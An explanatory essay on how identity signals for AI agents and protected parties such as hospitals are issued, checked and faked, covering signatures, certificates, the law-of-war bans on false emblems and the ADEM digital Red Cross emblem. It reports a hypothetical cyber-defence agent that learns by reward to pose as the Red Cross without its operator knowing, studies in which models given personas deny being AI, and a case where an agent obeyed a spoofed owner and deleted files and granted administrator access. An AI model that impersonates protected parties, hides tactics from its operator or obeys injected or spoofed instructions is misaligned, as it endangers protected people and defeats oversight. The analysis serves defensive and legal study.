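# Identity signals for AI agents and protected parties: how they are issued, checked and faked

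## What an identity signal proves and how impersonation works

An identity signal is any mark, message or credential that a party uses to state who or what it is. Examples include a passport, a doctor's badge and the red cross on a hospital roof. Software has identity signals too, and more now depends on them because of AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions, such as browsing, sending messages or buying, with limited human direction. Agents often deal with people and machines that have never met them and need some way to tell them from impostors.

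Suppose a family doctor's practice receives a message under the name of a hospital's AI assistant. The sender describes a patient who has just arrived unconscious and asks for her medication list within minutes. Delay could harm her if the request is genuine, but answering a false request would give her medical record to a stranger. The practice can't rely on the wording, because any fraudster with a language model can produce a fluent and urgent request. The practice is the verifier, the party that checks an identity signal, and it first has to work out what it is checking.

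### Four claims in one introduction

A sender that calls itself "the hospital's AI assistant" makes claims about its kind, identity, status and authority. It claims to be an AI agent, rather than a nurse at a keyboard or a script that sends the same form each time, and to be this particular hospital's assistant. It also claims to represent a licensed hospital, which matters because the practice will answer a licensed hospital but would refuse a private caller. Finally, it claims that someone at the hospital allowed it to fetch outside records for this patient.

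One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. A hospital's real assistant may have no permission to request records. A nurse who is entitled to a record may request it through the assistant's account, in which case the claim about permission is true but the claim about kind is false, because a human is typing. Existing systems tend to settle one claim and leave the others open. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares several of them. A proof of personhood shows that its holder is a unique human without showing which one. An ORCID, the number that identifies a researcher in academic publishing, points to a particular person, but nobody can reliably check that whoever quotes the number is that person.

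Identifying "which one" also requires choosing a level of detail. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates the model (the trained artefact, which many unrelated services may share) from the agent (that model with the hospital's instructions and tools) and the workload (one running copy on one machine). It treats authority delegated by a person or organisation as a further layer, which any of these can carry. Chan and colleagues want identifiers for individual conversations, because two sessions of the same assistant can behave differently if an attacker has hijacked one. The practice may need only the hospital's name to decide how to respond, but an investigator who later needs to find which session leaked a record needs the session's identifier.

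### Who pretends to be what

Impersonation makes at least one of the four claims false, and the common forms differ in which.

| Pretence | In the hospital case | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent as an unspecified human | A bot writes as "a nurse on the ward" | Kind |
| An AI agent as a named person | A cloned voice rings the practice as the hospital's senior consultant | Kind, and which one |
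| Anyone as a protected party | A data thief writes as a hospital | Status |
| A script or a rival's agent as a known AI agent | A data-harvesting program sends its requests under the assistant's name | Which one |
| A human as an AI agent | A fraudster types the "assistant's" replies by hand | Kind |

A protected party is a person or organisation that others must not harm, or may give special trust, because of its status. Examples include medical services, aid organisations, licensed professionals and public officials.

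Posing as a known AI agent is probably the easiest of these. Chan and colleagues note that if a program merely includes an AI system's name in its requests, any attacker can copy the name. A human has a reason to pose as an AI agent wherever agents get something that people do not. For example, Chan and colleagues suggest letting AI systems skip CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep programs out, if they show an ID, which gives others a reason to claim the same privilege. Attackers can also combine these forms of impersonation, and a check against one may do nothing about another. For instance, proof that the sender is human will not expose the data thief, who is human.

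### From a key pair to a checked name

The standard technical answer starts with the hospital generating two matching large numbers: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it gives to anyone. To sign a message *m*, the assistant's software feeds *m* and the private key into a signing algorithm, which returns a short string, the signature *s*. The practice's software feeds *m*, *s* and the public key into a checking algorithm, which returns yes or no. If even one letter of *m* is changed, the answer becomes no. Cryptographers require that even an attacker who has the public key and can obtain signatures on messages they choose must be unable to produce a valid signature on any new message in a feasible amount of time.

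A successful signature check shows that the message has not changed since it was signed and that the signer had the private key, but not whose key it was.

Certificates fill that gap. A certificate is a small signed file in which a certificate authority, an organisation that specialises in such checks, vouches that a given public key belongs to a given name. The practice must then check the authority's signature with the authority's public key, which a higher authority may have certified in turn. The chain ends at a root, a key that the practice's software already holds because the maker of its browser or operating system put it there. These checks happen routinely without users noticing. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that a browser visiting a webpage uses a digital signature scheme to check that it has reached the authentic site.

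What an identity signal proves depends largely on what the authority checked before signing it. For a basic web certificate, the authority confirms only that the applicant controls the domain name, so the practice learns that the message comes from whoever controls the hospital's domain. This is good evidence of which hospital sent the message, but no evidence that the hospital is licensed to treat patients. Licensing is decided by a health regulator, so a signal of status needs the regulator, or someone acting for it, somewhere in the chain.

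Authorities also make mistakes, and attackers have broken into some of them. For that reason, authorities submit the web certificates they issue to public certificate logs, which anyone can read and nobody can secretly alter. The major browsers reject a certificate without evidence that it was submitted. The logs don't prevent bad certificates, but the hospital can watch them for a certificate in its own name that it never ordered.

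Every certificate has an expiry date. If the hospital loses control of its key before then, it asks the authority to revoke the certificate, and the authority publishes the revocation. This protects only verifiers that check for revocation, and some software accepts a certificate when it can't complete the check, because otherwise an outage at the authority would block legitimate sites too. Short certificate lifetimes are a more reliable protection because they leave a thief little time to use a stolen key.

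None of this shows what software is using the key, but secure hardware can help. Some machines contain a protected chip, or a protected part of the processor, that holds a private key and never releases it. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the machine's software as it loads. When a verifier sends a random number, the hardware signs the number and the fingerprint together, and the manufacturer vouches for the signing key with a certificate. Engineers call this attestation. The practice, or a service it relies on, then compares the fingerprint with the one the hospital has published for its assistant.

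Unlike a person, an AI agent can be copied. Anyone who obtains its model, software image or access key can run it again, and Otsuka and colleagues point out that the copies are cryptographically indistinguishable. They argue that nobody can enforce the rule that an identity belongs to one running instance unless that identity is tied to hardware. Even then, they note, the check authenticates what they call the container and not the content. An agent with valid credentials can exceed its mandate a moment after the check, for instance because an attacker has hidden instructions in a document that it reads (a prompt injection). The practice could then receive a request that nobody at the hospital wanted, with a valid signature from the right machine running the right software.

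### Four ways past a sound signature

Chan and colleagues list four conditions for a receiver to trust an ID. The ID must arrive unaltered, its claimed author must be the real one, it must belong to the system presenting it, and the receiver must trust the author. Signatures and certificates protect well against alteration in transit and forged authorship. They do less to secure the link between an ID and the system presenting it, which engineers call binding, and they cannot make an author trustworthy. An impostor who cannot forge a signature targets these two weaknesses instead.

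The most direct method is to steal the private key. Every check then succeeds until the hospital notices and revokes the key. Hardware that never releases the key makes theft much harder, but many organisations are far from using it. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. An API key is a secret string that the program sends with each request. It is weaker than a private key because every server that receives it could copy it. When several agents share one, a single leak exposes them all, and nobody can tell from the logs which of them acted.

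An attacker can impersonate the assistant without its key through replay, which means capturing something the assistant really signed and using it again. If the assistant proves its identity with a reusable token, in effect a signed note reading "the bearer is the hospital's assistant", anyone who copies the token can attach it to their own requests. The remedy is to make each signature valid for only one use. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposed token of this type, in which the agent signs every request afresh, and the signature covers the action, the address, the time and a number that never recurs. A copied signature is then valid only for the original request, and a verifier that keeps a record of recent numbers will reject it the second time. Signed agent traffic on the web relies on the same idea.

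Freshness does not stop a relay, in which the impostor passes messages to and from the genuine bearer as they arrive. When the practice sends a new random number to the supposed assistant, the impostor forwards it to the real one and returns the signed answer. The assistant can prevent this by also signing the name of the party it believes it is answering and details of the connection, which makes the answer invalid anywhere else.

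This defence doesn't stop an impostor who persuades the hospital's AI assistant to send the request itself, because the assistant signs everything it sends. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it has real authority, but someone else's input decides how it uses that authority. The signature is fresh and names the right recipient, but the claim that the request is permitted is false, and the signature doesn't cover that claim.

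A look-alike name is the least technical of the four. The impostor registers the hospital's domain name with an added hyphen or a different ending, then applies for a certificate. The authority correctly issues one because the applicant does control that domain. The practice then verifies the wrong name. Stronger signatures cannot help because nothing in the chain is false. A directory of hospital addresses that the practice obtained beforehand would help, as would a regulator's signature tying the name to a licence. The hospital can also search the certificate logs for names close to its own, though it has to guess the variants.

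### Marks that are present and marks that are missing

Suppose a share *c* of genuine hospital assistants carry a valid mark, and a share *f* of impostors manage to show one by any of the methods above. By Bayes' rule, a valid mark multiplies the odds that the sender is genuine by *c*/*f*, and a missing mark multiplies the odds that the sender is an impostor by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *c*). If *f* is one in a thousand and only 10% of genuine assistants carry the mark, a valid mark is already strong evidence, with a factor of 100. A missing mark is very weak evidence, with a factor of 1.11, because most genuine assistants have no mark either. If 99% of genuine assistants carry the mark, a missing mark is also strong evidence, with a factor of about 100.

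So a valid mark is evidence about its bearer from the day a scheme starts, provided fakes are rare, but a missing mark shows little until nearly everyone entitled to one has it. HTTPS, the secure web connection that depends on certificates, is now that widespread. According to Chan and colleagues, it became the norm gradually and without central enforcement, through pressure from browsers, search engines and other organisations, and browsers can now reasonably warn about a site that lacks it. IDs for AI agents are not yet that common. Presumably for this reason, Chan and colleagues recommend that services still admit AI systems without IDs, perhaps with a cap on their number of requests where money is involved.

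An impostor who cannot fake a mark has no reason to show a bad one. In *Problem Statement for a Digital Emblem*, a draft on extending the Red Cross emblem to computer networks, Linker (2024) expects that unprotected systems will show no emblem, never an invalid one. The problem is worse for labels that burden their bearer. An operator who wants an AI agent to pass for a human will leave off the label "AI".

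### If a signature scheme fails

All of this assumes that nobody can work out a private key from the public one. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found on HAWK, a signature scheme that was under consideration as a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The model took about 60 hours, with one researcher guiding it. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering the private key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Recovering larger keys remained impractical, and nobody had deployed the scheme.

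In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and saw no immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier, three US agencies, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, had made the slightly narrower statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) thinks 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of today's web traffic, are likely broken or much weaker than experts believed. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, he infers this from the list of methods that the NSA told operators to look for, but no official has confirmed it. The replacements, post-quantum schemes designed to resist quantum computers, appear sound. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, remains confident in its post-quantum standards, and Anthropic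 and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to such schemes by mid-2027.

A broken signature scheme would be worse for identity signals than a stolen key. The forger needs only the public key, so there is no theft to notice, and a new key of the same type is as weak as the old one. Upgrading is also awkward because, as Valsorda observes, authentication is secure only once no vulnerable trust anchor remains. Even if the hospital adopts a new scheme, a forger can sign as the hospital under a root of the old type as long as the practice's software still accepts that root.

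## False protective signs in the law of war, and machines that deceive machines

In an armed conflict, a hospital identifies itself so that armies will spare it. It displays one of three emblems on a white background: the red cross, the red crescent or the red crystal, a diamond-shaped frame that states added in 2005. A model law from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) confirms that all three have equal status under the Geneva Conventions.

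The emblem shows that a hospital is protected, but the hospital's right to protection comes from treating the sick and wounded. The treaty annex on identification, reprinted in the ICRC's *Emblem*, states that its rules "do not in and of themselves establish the right to protection". An army that knows a building is a hospital must therefore spare it even if the roof has no emblem, and painting a cross on an ammunition depot gives it no legal protection.

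An army's medical units display the emblem under the direction of the military authorities, and a civilian hospital may display it only if its state agrees. The annex also provides for signals that instruments can read. For instance, a medical transport can broadcast its position and route by radio, or respond to radar with a transponder code that the authorities have assigned to it and shared with all parties.

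### The bans in Articles 37 to 39

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, has several bans on false signs, which differ in what a prosecutor or an opposing state would have to show. The wording below follows the text that the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs publishes.

| Provision | Banned conduct | Intent needed? | Harm needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
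| Article 37(1) | Killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy | Yes | Yes |
| Article 38(1), first sentence | Improper use of the red cross, the red crescent, or other emblems and signals in the Conventions or the Protocol | Not in the text | No |
| Article 38(1), second sentence | Deliberate misuse of other recognised protective signs, such as the flag of truce or the emblem of cultural property | Yes | No |
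| Article 38(2) | Use of the United Nations emblem without UN authorisation | Not in the text | No |
| Article 39(1) | Use of the flags, insignia or uniforms of neutral states and others outside the conflict | Not in the text | No |
| Article 39(2) | Use of the enemy's flags, insignia or uniforms in an attack, or to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations | Outside an attack, a military purpose | No |

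*Perfidy and ruses of war*, from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), lists four conditions for the ban on perfidy to apply. The deception must concern a protection that the law of war grants, it must invite the adversary's confidence in that protection, the deceiver must intend to betray that confidence, and someone must die or be injured as a result. Capture also counts under the Protocol's text, though the United States, which has not joined the Protocol, does not accept that part as binding on everyone. Damage to property or data alone is not enough.

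Deceptions that break none of these bans, such as camouflage, decoys and false information, are lawful ruses of war. Price (2020), in *Perfidy in Cyberspace*, gives an example of why the bans have to be kept apart. Soldiers who send out a party under a white flag merely to gain time act perfidiously, but they do not break Article 37 because nobody is killed, injured or captured. They still break the law by misusing the flag of truce.

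Using the red cross emblem for anything other than its purpose is enough for a breach. If the use is wilful and perfidious and causes death or serious injury, it is also a grave breach of the Protocol, and therefore a war crime.

Faked video and audio of protected persons fall under the same rules. In *"Deepfakes" and the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen and Crocket (2020) imagine a fake video in which a chief of defence staff announces that the enemy has surrendered and orders troops to stand down. The enemy then enters and attacks. This is perfidy because the attack works only if the defenders respect the law on surrender. A fake video that sends supplies to the wrong place is a ruse. *Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions* (2025) adds a simulated medical evacuation and a simulated civilian distress call as possible perfidy, which seems right. It also includes fake orders that lead troops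 into capture, which is harder to accept because the troops obey out of trust in their commander and nobody has claimed legal protection.

### What false marks cost honest bearers

Suppose a region has 100 protected computer systems, such as hospital servers, and 900 military ones. Ninety of the protected systems carry a protective mark, and so do nine (1%) of the military ones. If an attacker comes across a marked system, the probability that it is protected is 90/99, or about 91%. If 10% of the military systems carry the mark instead, there are 90 false marks and the probability falls to 90/180, or 50%.

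The hospitals' mark is now much weaker evidence of protection, although the hospitals have done nothing differently. Military systems outnumber protected ones nine to one, so if even a small share of them use the mark falsely, they can match the honest users in number. A hospital that removed its mark would look even more like a military target, because only about 1% of unmarked systems are protected. Removing it would help only if attackers were hunting for marked targets.

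The false marks also make obeying the law a greater military disadvantage. At 1%, an attacker that spares every marked system gives up nine military targets, or one for every ten protected systems spared. At 10%, it gives up 90, or one for every protected system spared. Under Article 52 of the Protocol, armies must still hold back when they doubt whether a normally civilian object serves a military purpose. But a commander who keeps losing people to falsely marked systems will find that rule harder to follow, and hospitals will suffer if the commander stops following it.

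### An agent that learns to pose as the Red Cross

In the cases so far, a person decides to misuse a protective sign. The Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (Kwik and Wiese, 2025) asks whether software could start doing so unprompted. Its example is an autonomous cyber defence agent, a program that detects attacks on a military network and chooses the response itself. Developers train the agent by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and comes to favour those that earn more reward. It earns more when fewer attacks occur.

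To discover this tactic, the agent first needs some evidence that posing as a protected party would reduce attacks. Kwik and Wiese suggest that it could learn this from attack records, if systems linked to the ICRC are attacked less often, or from one of the many web pages about the ICRC's protected status. It also needs to be able to imitate such a party, and many such agents can already set up decoys that imitate other systems on a network. If the opponent respects the law, making the network look like a Red Cross asset would reduce attacks and so raise the agent's reward, and the operator might never find out.

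The idea that an AI agent might defend a network by posing as the Red Cross is hypothetical. Nobody has reported a real case, though some of the techniques it would need exist. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), a simulated defender places decoys that the attacker cannot tell from normal machines, and *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) describes trained agents that set up decoy services. But those decoys imitate ordinary machines, and an agent can learn to pose as the Red Cross by trial and error only if the attackers it trains against spare the Red Cross. An agent built on a language model seems more likely to adopt the tactic, since its training text may have described the emblem before the agent defended any network.

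Kwik and Wiese think the operator's ignorance would be no excuse, because the ban on improper use is absolute. They cite a legal commentary under which misuse breaches Article 38 "whether or not deception was consummated". But that phrase concerns whether anyone was deceived, and leaves open whether anyone must have intended to show the sign. The treaty's wording supports their view better, because the first sentence of Article 38(1), which covers the red cross, omits the word "deliberately". That word appears in the second sentence, which weakens their case for the flag of truce and the emblem of cultural property. Even for the red cross, probably only the state would be in breach, because a war crime requires a person who acted wilfully.

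Other disguises would be easier to justify legally. Kwik and Wiese think an agent that only defends a military network is probably allowed to disguise it as a civilian one, because the law bans feigning civilian status mainly as a means to kill, injure or capture. Whether an agent may pose as the enemy depends on how broadly Article 39(2) applies. Its text bans using enemy insignia to shield military operations, but some states and experts hold that states outside the Protocol need to avoid enemy insignia only during attacks.

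It is also unclear what counts as an emblem online. A website with a red cross on it is a fairly easy case, but lawyers disagree about domain names, network addresses and metadata. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 is an influential but non-binding guide to how international law applies to cyber operations. According to Price, its experts disagreed over whether sending an email from a false icrc.org address counts as improper use of the emblem. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 15*, by Mačák and Horowitz, attackers hijack an aid app called "e-Red Cross" and announce a false aid delivery, and the crowd that gathers blocks a bridge that enemy reinforcements need. *Scenario 15* concludes that this is arguably improper use, partly because the Geneva Conventions protect the words "Red Cross" as well as the symbol. It is not perfidy, because the attackers deceived civilians and not their adversary.

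Kwik and Wiese propose two remedies. Developers could add supervised training in which humans mark certain domains, signs and addresses as off limits, though they concede that this is technically difficult when an agent has so many possible actions and observations. Protected organisations could also adopt signed digital emblems such as ADEM, the ICRC's Authenticated Digital Emblem, which an agent would be very unlikely to fake. However, an agent would still benefit from posing as a protected system as long as attackers also spare systems that show an unsigned cross.

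### What experiments have tested so far

There appears to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which a model with a goal and an opportunity took on a protected identity without anyone suggesting it. Existing studies test related questions.

*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) comes closest. Diep told sixteen open-weight models to act as various professionals and asked them about their expertise, such as how they had acquired it. With no assigned role, the models acknowledged being AI in 99.8% of answers. When told to act as a neurosurgeon, they did so in only 24.0%, and some described medical school and surgical residencies. In a separate test, adding the instruction "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%. An assigned identity can therefore easily stop a model from disclosing that it is an AI, but Diep's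 prompts supplied the false identity, so the results don't show whether a model would choose one because it was useful.

In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (2025), attacking agents impersonate other people to fake their consent to the release of private information. This is closer to strategic deception, but the people impersonated are private individuals with no protected status.

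Tests on the law of war mostly check whether a model would attack a protected party. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts. Legal compliance ranged from 92.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31.0% for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that can run on a laptop. The paper sorts violations into disproportionate force, attacks on protected sites, attacks on civilians, restricted weapons and a small miscellaneous group, with no category for false signs. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a test by Mavi and colleagues, who gave eight models 322 prompts that openly sought violations and found that the models refused at high rates. Refusing an openly illegal request is a different skill from noticing that a clever way to reduce attacks is illegal, and only the second skill would stop the agent that Kwik and Wiese describe.

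### Can anyone deceive a machine, in law?

Machines can act on false identities. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a tester changed their display name on the chat service Discord to that of an AI agent's owner and wrote to the agent in a new channel. The agent accepted the name and complied with requests to shut down, delete files and hand over administrator access. This does not settle whether such an agent has been deceived in the sense of Article 37, which refers to inviting an adversary's "confidence" and leading "him to believe" something.

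Price, a military lawyer in the US Marine Corps, adapts a case from the Tallinn Manual. An enemy sends malware to the internet-connected pacemakers of senior officials. The pacemakers accept it as an update from their civilian manufacturer, and some officials die. A majority of the Tallinn experts considered this perfidy, reasoning that an adversary's confidence includes that of its computer systems. The minority held that "confidence presupposes human involvement". Mačák and Horowitz discuss a similar attack on a commander's insulin pump and leave the question open, because no human on the victim's side exercised judgment.

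Price agrees with the minority. Article 37 is about killing, injuring or capturing an adversary, and nobody can kill or injure a computer in that sense. The International Criminal Court's definition of the war crime likewise requires the confidence or belief "of one or more persons". A pacemaker checks whether the update meets certain conditions and installs it if so, without forming any belief about legal protection.

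Price also thinks a wider rule would be bad. The ban exists so that enemies can still trust each other's word on matters such as surrender, and so that soldiers who spare civilians aren't killed for it. Protecting an army's trust in its own software would serve neither purpose. The law already allows armies to use stolen enemy passwords, because each side is responsible for guarding its own. And since nearly all of cyberspace is civilian, malware can hardly hide without resembling civilian code, so Price expects states would ignore a rule against such disguise.

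Price concedes that his position has an awkward result. Sending malware to a pacemaker as an update is perfidy if the owner is tricked into approving it on a phone, but not if the pacemaker installs it automatically. He accepts the difference because only the first attack abuses a person's trust.

White, Kwik and Velenczei (2026), in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*, propose a functional reading instead. On this reading, a machine relies on a signal if the signal causes it to do what the law requires towards a protected party, such as holding its fire, regardless of what goes on inside the machine. They still require human intent, on the part of those who design, deploy or direct the deceiving system. Their definition does not cover an agent that comes up with the deception unprompted.

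Their main argument is what they call a compliance paradox. The more reliably an army's AI respects protected status, the more an enemy gains by faking it. If the law permitted such fakes, armies would have a reason to make their systems respect that status less. Those systems might behave like the small models that Li and colleagues tested in *WARBENCH*, which frequently authorised strikes on hospitals with no sign of having recognised that hospitals are protected. A red cross, real or false, would not stop such a model from authorising a strike.

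Price also considered this problem and would solve it by changing the emblem rules. Any ban is also of doubtful use against an enemy willing to break it. But the paradox shows that deceiving a machine can damage the trust Price wants to protect. If armies stop programming their weapons to respect the emblem, real medical convoys will be hit, even though no human was deceived.

The pacemaker may be a poor test of the disagreement. It accepted the malware as genuine, but it was not acting on anyone's protected status, so on the functional reading this is probably not perfidy. Price's objection that computers do not act on protected status does not apply, however, to a weapon system that holds fire whenever it classifies something as "medical".

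### The convoy

White, Kwik and Velenczei describe such a system. In their example, an AI surveillance platform detects a convoy at dusk and classifies it as medical because it emits recognised humanitarian transponder codes, moves like an evacuation and has digital signatures that match a registry of protected parties. The platform recommends holding fire, and the weapons control system follows the recommendation. The convoy's unmanned vehicles then release armed drones that kill defending soldiers.

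This is perfidy on the functional reading but not on Price's, because no person believed anything. Even on his reading, using the codes breaches Article 38 if they are among those reserved for medical transports, whoever or whatever received them. The disagreement then affects how serious the offence is, because the war crime of perfidious use of a protective sign requires a violation of Article 37.

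Suppose an officer had read the word "medical" on a screen and called off the strike. Price would presumably call that perfidy, since a person believed the false claim and soldiers died as a result. But the attacker has done the same thing in both cases, and may not know whether the other side keeps a human in the loop. It is hard to see why the attacker's guilt should depend on that.

The most difficult case involves no recognised sign. White, Kwik and Velenczei point out that an attacker could broadcast what seems to be random noise, designed to make the enemy's classifier label its source a medical convoy. Article 38 would probably not cover this, because nobody has used an emblem or a recognised signal. Article 37 wouldn't apply either if it requires that a human be deceived, and the killing would then be a lawful ruse. Price foresaw a version of the problem in which a soldier's clothing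 carries stickers that humans cannot see but a weapon reads as a red cross. He suggests extending the emblem rule to images intended to look like an emblem to a machine. This would cover the stickers but not the noise, which imitates no emblem and would need a broader rule.

The functional reading covers the noise without a new treaty, provided the attacker designed the noise to make the machine treat the convoy as protected and then exploited the result. It seems the better interpretation for weapons that open or hold fire without a human decision. A pattern that makes a classifier label a target as bushes is camouflage, and one that makes it label the target as an ambulance is perfidy if people die. The reading doesn't settle every case, though, because a pattern might only lower the classifier's confidence enough that the weapon holds fire. White, Kwik and Velenczei accept that the line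 between ruses, electronic warfare and perfidy will be harder to draw.

Machines also change the scale of the problem, because human perfidy needs people willing to commit it, whereas a spoof that works on one enemy system can be copied to a whole fleet. In the example of the 900 military systems, a single software update could take false marking from 1% to 10%. Defenders could train their systems to recognise fakes, although an exact copy of an unsigned transponder code has no telltale signs. There is some evidence from ordinary cyber defence that recognising fakes matters, because *Rouxii* (2026) reports that decoys' effect on AI attackers changes sharply once the attackers know the telltale signs.

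Proving intent may be the largest practical obstacle. A state that had built the spoof on purpose could claim that its system learned it unprompted, much as Kwik and Wiese describe. If believed, that claim would defeat a charge of perfidy but not, on Kwik and Wiese's reading, a charge of improper use of the red cross. White, Kwik and Velenczei expect that testing such a claim would require forensic access to the system and knowledge of how its designers built it, and a state at war is unlikely to give its enemy either.

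## How a digital Red Cross emblem is issued and checked

A digital emblem is a machine-readable sign that an asset is protected under a legal or other agreed framework. A pilot can see a red cross painted on a roof, but an attacker who reaches a hospital's patient-record server over the internet sees only a network address and some replies from its software. An army depot's server can look much like it. *Digitalizing the Red Cross, Red Crescent and Red Crystal Emblems* (Rodenhäuser, Vignati and colleagues, 2022), a report for the ICRC, describes a hypothetical war between two countries, Boronia and Banksia. Banksia is writing malware that spreads by itself through the logistics software behind Boronia's military supplies. Its operators discover that a hospital runs the same software when they notice the digital emblem on the hospital's systems. The Banksian commander then tells the programmers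 to make the malware spare marked systems.

No digital Red Cross emblem has legal force yet. The leading design is the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM), which researchers at ETH Zurich helped to develop. The ICRC chose ADEM after nearly four years of consultations because it best met the operational and legal requirements, according to the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*. *ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026), a January draft, describes how it works.

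### What the emblem contains

An ADEM emblem is normally a short signed file. It lists one or more assets, each identified by a domain name or an IP address. A domain name with a leading asterisk, such as `*.hospital.example`, covers the domain and everything under it.

An emblem for a domain name covers every program reachable at the addresses that the DNS, the internet's public directory of names, lists for that domain. If a hospital's website shares an address with a hundred other customers of the same hosting company, an emblem for the website would mark them all. Linker therefore allows emblems only for assets that serve only protected purposes, so this hospital would first need its own address. Rodenhäuser and colleagues also hoped to mark individual data, such as medical files in a commercial cloud, but ADEM's identifiers cannot single out a file.

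The emblem also gives the time of issue, a start time and an expiry time, and it should name the issuer. The sample emblem in Linker's draft is valid for about 31 days. Two optional fields restrict the emblem's use. One gives its purpose, either "protective" or "indicative" (showing a link to the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement without claiming protection in war). The other lists the channels through which the emblem may travel: the DNS, or two simple types of network message, ICMP and UDP.

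### Endorsements and their limits

A signature alone doesn't show whose key made it, so ADEM adds endorsements. In an endorsement, an authority signs a statement that a given key belongs to a given organisation and that the organisation may issue emblems. States are the obvious authorities, though Linker also allows non-governmental organisations. ADEM identifies each organisation by its web domain, and the website must contain enough information for a reader to identify the real-world organisation.

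An endorsement can carry limits, and the verifier's software tests the emblem against each of them:

- **Assets.** Every identifier in the emblem must fall within the endorsement's list. Names and addresses don't mix, so an endorsement limited to `*.hospital.example` cannot support an emblem that lists an IP address, even if the hospital's name leads to that address.
- **Lifetime.** The emblem's start time plus the maximum lifetime must be no earlier than its expiry time.
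- **Purpose and channel.** The emblem may not claim a purpose or allow a channel that the endorsement leaves out.

The authority also decides whether the endorsed key may endorse further keys. With that permission, a hospital can keep its main key, which Linker calls a root key, on a machine with no internet connection. The hospital uses it only to endorse a second key, which signs the emblems day to day. If someone steals the second key, the hospital can endorse a replacement without going back to the authority.

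Organisations must also commit to their root keys in public. The hospital puts a hash of its root key (a short fingerprint that in practice no other key shares) into a web certificate for its own domain, which then goes into the public certificate logs. Every endorsement signed with a root key must point to the log entry. An organisation therefore cannot secretly show one key to its allies and another to its enemies, or later deny that it used a key.

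### Eight possible results

The check uses the emblem, its endorsements and one public key that the verifier already trusts. Linker lists the eight possible results from weakest to strongest.

| Result | What the verifier has learned |
|---|---|
| UNSIGNED | The emblem has no signature, so anyone could have written it |
| INVALID | A signature, date, limit or link in the chain failed |
| SIGNED-UNTRUSTED | The signatures are sound, but they lead to no key that the verifier trusts |
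| SIGNED-TRUSTED | The signatures are sound, and the trusted key made one of them |
| ORGANIZATIONAL-UNTRUSTED | A named organisation has publicly committed to the root key |
| ORGANIZATIONAL-TRUSTED | The same, and that root key is the trusted key |
| ENDORSED-UNTRUSTED | An outside authority vouches for the organisation, but its key is not the trusted key |
| ENDORSED-TRUSTED | The outside authority that holds the trusted key vouches for the organisation |

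The software checks the levels in order. It first checks the issuer's own chain, from the emblem up to the root key, without considering outside endorsements. If the emblem does not identify an issuer, the check ends there. Otherwise the software checks that the issuer has committed to its root key. Finally it checks the outside endorsements and discards any that has expired, is for a different key or sets a limit that the emblem breaks. It reports the best trusted result, the best untrusted result if that ranks higher, and the authorities whose endorsements passed.

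Linker includes the SIGNED levels for emergencies. A field hospital might have no time to set up a domain and certificates, but it could send its public key to both armies another way, such as by courier. An army that accepts the key would get the result SIGNED-TRUSTED. If the hospital has no such way to send the key, the result is SIGNED-UNTRUSTED, and Linker strongly recommends against accepting the emblem.

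At the bottom of the scale, UNSIGNED ranks below INVALID, yet Linker writes that an emblem with any result except INVALID marks its asset as protected. An unsigned emblem is then roughly equivalent to a painted cross, which anyone can make.

The draft also has conflicting rules for an emblem whose outside endorsements all fail. One step of the procedure returns INVALID, but in a note below it, the emblem only drops to the organisational level. The note makes more sense, because under the INVALID rule a hospital whose only endorsement had expired could improve its result by deleting that endorsement.

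### A hospital server and an enemy unit

Suppose a Boronian hospital wants to mark its patient-record server, `records.hospital.example`. It creates a root key, commits to it in a web certificate and sends the public half to Boronia's health ministry. The ministry confirms that the hospital is what it claims to be and signs an endorsement. The endorsement covers `*.hospital.example`, permits protective use only and limits each emblem to seven days. The hospital then uses its root key to endorse a signing key, and uses the signing key to sign an emblem for the server. The emblem runs from 1 March to 6 March, which is within the seven-day limit.

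On 3 March a Banksian cyber unit finds the server and checks it. The unit trusts its own government and one neutral state but not Boronia's ministry, so it runs the check twice, once with each trusted party's key. Both runs find that the signatures are valid, the hospital's root key is in the log and the ministry's endorsement passes, but neither trusted key appears anywhere. Both therefore return ENDORSED-UNTRUSTED, with the ministry named as the endorser.

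The neutral state could change this by endorsing the hospital's root key directly, and the unit would then get ENDORSED-TRUSTED. Endorsing the ministry would not be enough, because ADEM counts only outside endorsements of the issuer's own root key. The neutral state would therefore have to endorse every Boronian hospital separately. If the unit had instead obtained the hospital's root key through a reliable channel before the war, it would get two results, ORGANIZATIONAL-TRUSTED and ENDORSED-UNTRUSTED.

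A result of ENDORSED-UNTRUSTED does not permit an attack, because the hospital's protection never depended on an emblem. The result does show the unit whose endorsement it would be relying on.

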